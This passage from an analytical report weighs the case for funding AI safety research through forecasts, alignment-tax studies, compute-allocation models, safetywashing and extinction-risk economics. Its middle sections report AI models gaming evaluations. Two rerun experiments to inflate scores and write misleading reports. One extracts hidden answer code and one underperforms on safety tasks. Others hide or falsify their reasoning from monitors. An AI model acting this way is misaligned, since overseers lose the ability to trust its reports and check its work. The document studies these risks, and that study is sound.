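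These forecasts concern somewhat different events, but the case for waiting gets weaker every year even if the expected date never moves. Someone who had always expected 2040 would have had 26 years to prepare in 2014, and would have 14 now. Erdil's median is long, but he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even a funder who shares his forecast might therefore have very little time.

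The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

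The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in their fastest model. They then extrapolated in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

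The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on AI companies' reports about themselves. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the METR report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

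Their forecasts have also changed a good deal. They moved later during 2025, according to a chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The group is right to revise its forecasts as evidence arrives, but a funder would be unwise to build a ten-year budget around whichever forecast is current.

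The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates two views that claims about superintelligence usually combine, one about where AI is heading and another about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic can accept that AI is gradually automating its own development and still think 2027 is far too early to expect superintelligence.

Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that nobody should feel sure, because the evidence isn't good enough to settle it. As of July 2026 his own median was 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century. For the eight-year programme, the forecasts give very different deadlines:

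| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Latest start for an eight-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2019 |
| Ord | AI that transforms the world | 2038 | 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 2032 |

Even if one of the two later dates is right, the programme would have to start within about six years. Given Ord's range, a funder who plans for exactly 2038 will probably have the wrong date.

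### What remains of the objection at 3, 10 and 20 years

If dangerous systems arrive in three years, it is too late for the eight-year programme, and a student who starts a doctorate now may not finish in time. This objection affects only which work to fund. Funders should favour short projects that existing teams can do on existing models, such as better tests for deception or filters for dangerous requests, and give less priority to recruiting undergraduates. They may also have to spend more on getting developers to adopt known methods, since there would be little time to invent new ones.

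With ten years to go, long programmes need to start almost at once. So does training, because someone who begins a doctorate today could contribute for about half of that time. Researchers might still study the wrong systems, which is a reason not to bet heavily on one design. A funder can back several approaches and review them every couple of years, though some of the work will lead nowhere.

Ng's objection is strongest if AI is 20 years away. Much specific research could then wait for better tools and clearer problems, and some safety work becomes easier once the real system exists. But recruiting researchers and setting the field's direction would be at their most valuable, and they cost much less than the tens of billions of dollars a year in the corrected version of Jones's estimate. A 20-year timeline therefore supports spending modestly on people and institutions now, rather than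 spending nothing.

The timing of superhuman AI matters much less for research on harms that AI systems already cause. Research that prevents AI-assisted fraud, for example, is useful next year whether superhuman AI arrives in 2027 or 2060.

Since nobody knows which of these cases is real, Ord recommends that different people prepare for different dates. Someone who can achieve something this year should do it, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up just because AI might arrive first. He estimates that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to the risk of an early arrival. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a one-year project, it is still much better.

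### Leaving safety research to AI

A newer argument uses forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon as a reason to wait. It holds that if AI will soon do research better and more cheaply than people can, funders shouldn't pay people to do safety research now. Suppose a dollar will buy ten times as much safety research in three years, because AI will do most of the work. A funder with $100 million who waits could then buy what would cost $1 billion today.

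AI already does some of this work. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) wrote in *When AI Builds AI* that by January 2026 AI systems had become increasingly integral to research at leading companies. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

But the same AI would also speed up capability research. If everything runs ten times faster, the eight-year programme takes just under ten months, but a danger that was three years away arrives in less than four months. The programme still finishes too late. Waiting helps only if AI speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if developers hold back capability research while the safety work catches up.

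People also need to know whether the AI's research is any good. Epoch AI tested this on an ordinary machine learning problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training an AI model. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper.

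GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result. On a generous assessment, its technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, but it made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding the part that broke the task's rules, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

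Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original the models' techniques were.

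Newer models had an easier task because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several failed experiments. No model matched the human result, even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper in a separate experiment. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still an obstacle, as is coming up with them.

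The low scores come from only one task, and they may not last long. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The misleading write-ups are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to delegate safety research, because a more capable model could write more convincing ones.

They also fit other evidence about the same model. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat.

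Epoch could catch the inflated results because the task had a score and a human method for comparison. Safety research often has neither. AI has made real discoveries in mathematics, where an expert or a proof-checking program can confirm the answer. But no program can confirm that a new training method will stop a model from deceiving people in situations nobody has tested. A method that only appears to work could be worse than none if a developer relies on it to release a dangerous system.

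A model might also do worse on safety research than on other work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Without good tools for examining models, a supervisor who receives a weak result will struggle to tell whether the problem was too hard or the model held back.

The need to check an AI's work therefore limits how much delegation can achieve. Suppose a researcher needs six months to finish a project alone and one month to check one done by an AI. The researcher can then oversee 12 projects a year instead of finishing two. If checking also takes six months, delegating saves no time. Research that makes checking faster or more reliable is among the hardest to postpone, because people need it before they can trust what the AI produces.

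That research has to be updated continually. Epoch's test depended on a paper that the models had not seen, but by the time Epoch finished its write-up, developers had released models that had probably memorised the paper.

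## Does safety research slow AI down?

Safety research uses chips and researchers that could otherwise make AI systems more capable. Its results also lead developers to train models differently, block some requests and run tests before release. Those burdens come from the safety measures rather than the research, and better research often reduces them. Some safety research also makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development, which worries some critics more than any delay.

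### The alignment tax

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published an early measurement of the alignment tax. After they trained language models on human ratings of their answers, the models did worse on some standard language tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy Lin's team tried was model merging, which combines the model from before the training with the one from after it, but a slight loss remained.

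*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a new method of safety training, defines the tax on reasoning as

tax = R₀ − R, or zero if R is at least R₀

where R₀ is the model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and R is its score afterwards.

The tax can be very large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They took one such model and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable responses. In one version the responses were short refusals, and in the other they included long reasoning. The researchers then measured its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions:

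| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. This loss was the main drawback, since the safety training took only about ten minutes on eight chips.

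A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept such a loss, but the experiment was simple. Huang and colleagues tested three reasoning models, all derived from the same original model, and one of the tests has only 30 questions. The loss also depended on the training examples. Another model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lost only one percentage point on a science test when trained on the examples with long reasoning, possibly because a related DeepSeek model had written them. But its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

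Later work supports the idea that the examples matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote safety examples to resemble the model's own writing. Compared with ordinary training on the short refusals, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% and kept the model about as safe. The model lost more reasoning ability when the examples differed more from its own writing. Ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests effectively, so much of the damage in the earlier experiment may have been avoidable.

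The alignment tax also varies between models and skills. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), researchers strengthened the alignment of two small models. Scores on school mathematics problems fell from 57.0% to 54.7% for a model from Meta, but from 82.2% to 65.5% for one from Alibaba. Both models became better at avoiding common misconceptions, and their general knowledge changed little.

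These experiments don't show how large the tax is at the frontier. They mostly add safety training to a finished model, whereas a frontier developer can teach safety and other skills together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. It is hard to say how capable such a model would have been without the safety training. Tsoy also points out that developers can limit the loss by mixing examples that preserve useful skills into the safety training.

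### Refusals, filters and tests

A model that refused every request would give no harmful answers, so a low rate of harmful answers does not prove that a model is well trained. Huang and colleagues classify a request for "the f word in spanish" as harmful, so their test counts a refusal as the right response, even though a translator might need the answer. To measure how much refusals reduce a model's usefulness, researchers also have to count how many harmless requests it refuses.

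Even a very accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those but also 0.5% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Research that reduced the share of harmless requests blocked to 0.05% would prevent about 4,500 of those mistaken refusals without letting through any more malicious requests. The filter might be worth having even without that improvement, since one malicious request could do far more damage than thousands of mistaken refusals.

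Filters also need computing power. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company accounts, roughly one chip runs filters for every five that serve customers. Filtering would slow AI development only if the company took those chips from capability research, rather than raising prices or serving fewer customers.

Testing a model delays its release but doesn't have to delay development of the next one. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and tests each one for a month. If it trains the next model during the test, every model reaches customers one month late, so the sixth arrives after 25 months instead of 24. If it waits for the test results before starting the next model, the delays add up, and the sixth arrives after 30 months. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was of this second kind.

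Companies sometimes delay releases for safety. Anthropic says in the registration statement for its share sale that it has held back releases and limited who could use some models at first while its safety measures caught up, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). We can't infer from these practices how much safety delays releases on average, because a company may use the same weeks to fix ordinary faults or wait for more chips.

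### Who gives up the computing power?

Safety research competes for chips with capability research and customers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which of the two should give up computing power if a company does more safety research. The answer determines whether the research slows AI development at all.

In Gan's model, a share x of a company's computing power goes to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers:

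x + s + i = 1

The company begins with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, and its total computing power doubles every six months. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything. With the original shares, this period lasts 18 months.

If the extra safety research uses chips that would have served customers, new capabilities still arrive on time, but customers get less service. If it uses chips from capability research, new capabilities arrive later. In the baseline, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power, so halving its share reduces its speed to about 71%. Total computing power also keeps growing, so the takeoff period would last 22.1 months, only about four months longer than before.

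The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The chance of this happening in a given month, if it has not happened already, is

λ = (h + k × F′) × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the company's AI, and F′ is how fast it rises. The monthly risk of having AI that capable is h, and the risk from each further step is k. S is safety knowledge, and increasing it by about 0.7 halves the danger. Slower capability research means more months of exposure to h, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the most dangerous systems arrive.

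Safety knowledge grows each month in proportion to

½ + ½ × √(s/5%)

Doubling the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. At 5%, half of the learning comes from models the company already runs, so it needs no dedicated computing power. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns on the other half.

Gan limits what customers can lose to the equivalent of about 2.1 months of average service during the takeoff period. If the company keeps a constant split and takes the extra chips only from customers, this limit allows it to raise the safety share to 14.8%. Gan then compares the two ways of raising the share a little further:

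| | Chips from customers | Chips from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from moving one percentage point | None | 0.11 months |
| Risk reduction per unit of lost service, if customers can use the freed chips later | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Risk reduction per unit of lost service, if they cannot | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The end of the takeoff period frees chips that capability research no longer needs. If customers can use them at once, their service improves greatly, so delaying the end of the period does a lot of harm. Taking the extra safety computing from customers is then better than taking it from capability research. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, a delay does much less harm, and capability research is the better source. Under the baseline assumptions, the better source changes when customers can use 63.5% of all computing power after the takeoff period.

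If safety research uses chips taken from customers and gets a constant share of computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge protects people for longer. In that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. If the original chance of catastrophe is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Neither case delays any capability.

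These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and don't estimate what safety research would achieve. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. Because the model assumes that safety research is productive, more of it is bound to look effective. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one version where the danger continues, a constant split with the same loss to customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

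The advice about where to find the chips also depends on the assumptions. Under the baseline spending limit, capability research is a better source than customers if it starts with more than about 64% of the computing power, whether or not customers can use the freed chips. It also becomes the better source if society is willing to give up much more service, because customers then have few chips left and lose more with each one taken. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing. Gan concludes that a company like this should slow capability research instead of rationing its customers further. But the rest of the spending includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's share could be below 64%. The model also includes only one company and uses a 12-month limit on delay instead of a competitor that could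 react.

### When safety work speeds AI up

Training on human feedback shows how safety work can help the AI industry grow. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including safety researchers, taught simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips of the robots was better. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the approach on language models. In a 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a much larger model that wasn't. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, used a similar method.

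The same training that lowered models' scores on some language tests, an effect called an alignment tax, also made them much more useful to ordinary people. Developers might have found another way to make models follow instructions, so the research may have only made chatbots arrive sooner. Still, tests of translation or mathematics measure only part of safety training's effect on a product's value.

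Unsolved safety problems can also slow AI down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. According to these sources, some models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

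Two problems stood out in their accounts. More capable models are better at reward hacking, and may bypass safety restrictions to get a higher score. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Solving either problem might allow a release that would otherwise not happen.

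The evidence comes mainly from anonymous employees. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. But the companies' statements are consistent with the report. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. A model kept inside a company can still provide some benefits.

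More safety research could speed up deployment. This is good if the methods it produces make models safe. If they only hide the signs of danger, a company may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Critics also suspect that some work labelled as safety research is capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by examining benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If more capable models nearly always do better on a safety benchmark, a developer can raise its score by building a bigger model.

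The researchers calculated a single capability score for each model from 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of test results that varied most from one model to another, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one reverses the other.

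| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
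| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability.

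How closely calibration appears to track accuracy can depend on the measure used. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy, and lower scores are better. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time but always says it is 80% sure, while model B is right 60% of the time and says it is 60% sure. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but model A has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.24) because it is right more often. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

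Ren and colleagues compared finished models, so a high correlation in their results mostly shows that capability research raises many safety scores, not that safety research makes AI more capable. Safety research could still raise scores on a benchmark in a way that capability research does not. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, for example, scores for avoiding misconceptions rose while mathematics scores fell. Researchers can isolate such effects by comparing versions of the same model, but Ren and colleagues warn that developers often skip this comparison once a benchmark becomes popular.

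The results are better evidence of a labelling problem. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". It can happen because a company wants a better image, a researcher is applying for a safety grant, or a well-known safety team wrote the paper. Even honest researchers can disagree about what a test measures. Some use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. Huang and colleagues used it to measure how much reasoning ability models lose in safety training.

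The negative correlations mean that more capable models do worse on some safety measures, since they tend to know more about dangerous subjects. Similarly, in the 2025 reasoning experiment, reasoning training raised both accuracy and the rate of harmful answers. Developers cannot expect a more capable model to be safer in these respects, so safety research on these problems is less likely to duplicate what capability research would achieve anyway.

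The study used models from 2024 or earlier and left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks to compare. Its results can give a funder reason to be suspicious of a benchmark, but they don't show how much a particular safety project would speed up AI.

### Where capability research begins

Some proposals for pacing AI would limit the computing power that companies use for capability research, so they need to define capability research. Westover and Sheffield say that restricting the activities covered by the definition must substantially slow AI progress, even if companies try to disguise their work. Reasonable experts must also mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

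They say that counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet these requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their computing power to improve safety and give outsiders access to their models. Outside access also spreads power, along with information about what the models can do. If the distinction proves too hard to enforce, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development. They don't expect their definition to cover everything that makes AI more capable, and they treat activities that use little computing power as negligible.

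Larsen and Dean draw the line more strictly. They count computing power as used for capability research if the work advances capability at all, even if it also improves safety. Training on human feedback would probably count as capability research. To discourage relabelling, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they had not classified as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their use of computing power.

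A strict definition could therefore limit some useful safety research, while a loose one would let capability research continue under another name. One indication of the stakes comes from Gan's model, in which a regulator has to choose a fixed split of computing power before it knows how safety research works. Not knowing raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the baseline spending limit in versions where safety research does not advance capability, but the figure can reach 5.9 points in versions where it does. Safety research that also advances capability causes less delay and costs customers less, so a regulator that knew it did so could have assigned more computing power to it.

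A definition based on computing power can miss ideas, since sharing them takes almost none. Safety researchers who discuss capabilities in public sometimes assume that AI companies have already thought of anything they could say. Cameron D. (2026) argues in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* that this assumption is wrong, partly because complex questions have so many promising lines of thought that outsiders can contribute something new. A company would need computing power to test such an idea and build it into a model, so a limit on computing power could still apply at that stage.

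### One project, two externalities

These side effects complicate the claim that safety research is a public good. A published method that speeds up dangerous capabilities is still a public good in the economic sense, but the people it endangers can't opt out. Samuelson's condition still gives the right amount of such research, provided that the sum of marginal benefits includes the people for whom the benefit is negative.

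Suppose a company can spend $1 on one of two projects. The first detects deception by AI models, and the second makes chatbots both more useful and less harmful. With invented figures, the results might be:

| | Detecting deception | Improving chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the company | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Protection for outsiders | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Harm to outsiders from faster progress towards dangerous AI | $0.00 | −$2.00 |
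| Total benefit | $3.30 | $0.50 |

The company would choose the chatbots and make a profit of $0.50, although the project brings a net loss of $0.50 for everyone combined. It would turn down the work on deception, which would bring a net gain of $2.30. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for research that protects outsiders without giving companies much they can sell.

The ranking depends on how much people value faster AI. If better chatbots also brought outsiders $5 of benefits, such as cheaper medical advice, the second project would be worth $5.50, making it the better choice. But the company would still choose it without a subsidy, so public money would make more difference to the work on deception.

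Publishing a mixed result is also riskier than publishing a pure safety method, because careless developers can use the part that improves capability and ignore the rest. A funder could ask applicants to report how closely their benchmarks track general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for new safety tests, and to compare versions of the same model. This would identify some mislabelled projects but not every side effect. For example, few people in 2017 could have predicted that a way to train simulated robots would help turn language models into a mass-market product.

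## How much risk would AI's benefits justify?

Safety research may lower the risk from AI without removing it, so someone still has to decide how much of the remaining risk is worth taking. The possible benefits are very large. In his paper on safety spending, Jones imagines a hundred million virtual scientists of Einstein's calibre, who might bring cures for cancer, nearly free clean energy and general abundance. The same abilities could be misused, and he gives the example of a data centre full of expert AI biochemists that invents a virus ten times as deadly as smallpox.

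AI systems could also escape human control. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) expects this danger to rise with capability, because stronger models are more likely to pursue aims nobody meant to give them and are harder to contain. Humans could lose control gradually. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes both gradual disempowerment and extinction among the existential risks.

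### A gamble on faster growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) reduces the decision to a single choice, whether to use AI. Using it raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10%, but carries a one-time chance that AI kills everyone as soon as people start to use it. If humanity survives, people would consume about 33 times as much after 35 years as they do today, compared with twice as much without AI. Jones asks how high the chance of extinction could be before using AI stopped being worthwhile.

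The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption makes another dollar worth half as much to them. When γ is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and when γ is 3, an eighth.

For γ above 1, Jones values a year of life at

u(c) = ū − 1/((γ − 1)c^(γ−1))

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average, and being dead counts as 0. The constant ū is the most that a year could be worth to anyone, however rich. Jones sets it so that a year at today's consumption is worth 6, because US policy implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption of about $40,000. When γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes 6 + ln c, which has no upper limit. A year of life is then worth:

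| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's US average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 | 6.5 |

To get the value of a whole future, Jones adds up the years and gives later ones less weight. In his main example the weight falls by 2% a year, half of it for the ordinary chance of dying and half for a general preference for the present. With γ at 2, the calculation is short:

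1. Without AI, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.
2. With AI, if humanity survives, it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.
3. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the chance of extinction must be below 4.9%.

Growth five times as fast adds only about 5% to the value of the future, because people would get most of the benefit from ordinary growth anyway. Even infinite consumption, starting tomorrow, would raise the total only to 350. Jones gives these cut-offs for the largest acceptable chance of extinction:

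| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. The exact value still matters, because at 1.5, a common estimate in macroeconomics, his formula gives a cut-off of about 10% for faster growth alone, twice the figure for γ = 2.

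### Why longer lives raise the cut-off

Jones also supposes that AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2, the acceptable chance of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lower death rate. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the acceptable chance would still be about 26% by the same formula.

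Extra consumption makes each year slightly better, up to a ceiling, but extra years have no such ceiling in the model. After discounting, halving the death rate adds a third to the weight of a person's remaining years, from 50 to about 67. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change the chance of being alive in a given year.

Jones's spending paper cites an expert survey with a median risk of 5% or 10%. At γ = 2, this level of risk suggests that AI is too dangerous to use if it mostly makes people richer, but worth the gamble if it also doubles the length of life. A forecast about medicine can therefore matter more than a forecast about economic growth, even unlimited growth.

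Giving more weight to the distant future doesn't always lower the model's cut-off for acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all future generations would live longer. Jones first gets this result with a fixed birth rate, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He finds something similar with a fixed number of births, where doubling everyone's lifespan is worth up to a 50% chance of extinction if the future is not discounted at all. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt adding up years of life, whatever the population growth rate.

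### Growth without AI, and a six-month pause

In a simpler version of his model, Jones lets society switch AI off. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. People should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten times their annual consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. A year of life starts out worth six times annual consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. With γ at 1, it reaches ten after 40 years, and the total risk is 33%. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five, so nobody should switch the AI on.

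This version assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) assumes 2% growth instead. With γ just above 1, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With γ at 2 or 3, the best choice becomes not using the AI at all, because it adds only eight percentage points of growth for the same danger. The 2% assumption matters less if AI produces 30% growth, since 2% is then a poor substitute.

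Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety work that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI brings 30% growth. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in others. It helps only when extra consumption loses value slowly (a low γ), and then only if the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. It doesn't help people with a high γ, even though they are more cautious, because they would use the AI for only a few years anyway. A lower annual risk therefore benefits them little, and they lose early growth to the delay.

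The reductions in risk are assumptions, and Houlden points out that a pause without safety research would be unlikely to produce them. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but corrected the code in August 2025 after finding that it had missed better solutions. With the corrected code, a pause comes out as the best option in more cases.

### Adopting a technology that is hard to give up

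Jones assumes that everyone starts using AI at once, but in practice a hospital can adopt it before a school does. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast a new technology should spread when it may turn out to be harmful and some users won't be able to give it up. Schools, for instance, might be unable to remove chatbots after discovering that they harm learning.

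In their model, a sector of the economy should adopt the technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

The left side is the sector's gain this year. On the right, μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is what the sector would lose by being stuck. If the sector could always switch back, η would be 0 and any gain would justify adoption.

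Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with μ at 20%, λ at 5% and η at 50%. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Under Bayes' rule, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Adoption therefore starts slowly, in the least dangerous sectors, and speeds up later. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years.

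If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Safer uses begin sooner, but the most dangerous ones have to wait longer because the harm grows with the technology's power. If the damage in the worst sector is five times its output, being stuck with the technology at the start would cost that sector the equivalent of about 336 years of output at the slower rate of improvement and 2,050 years at the faster one.

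The second figure is so large partly because the damage grows almost as fast as the 4% discount rate and never stops. A sector able to limit the damage after a few decades could adopt much sooner. When the harm is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement instead leads to faster adoption.

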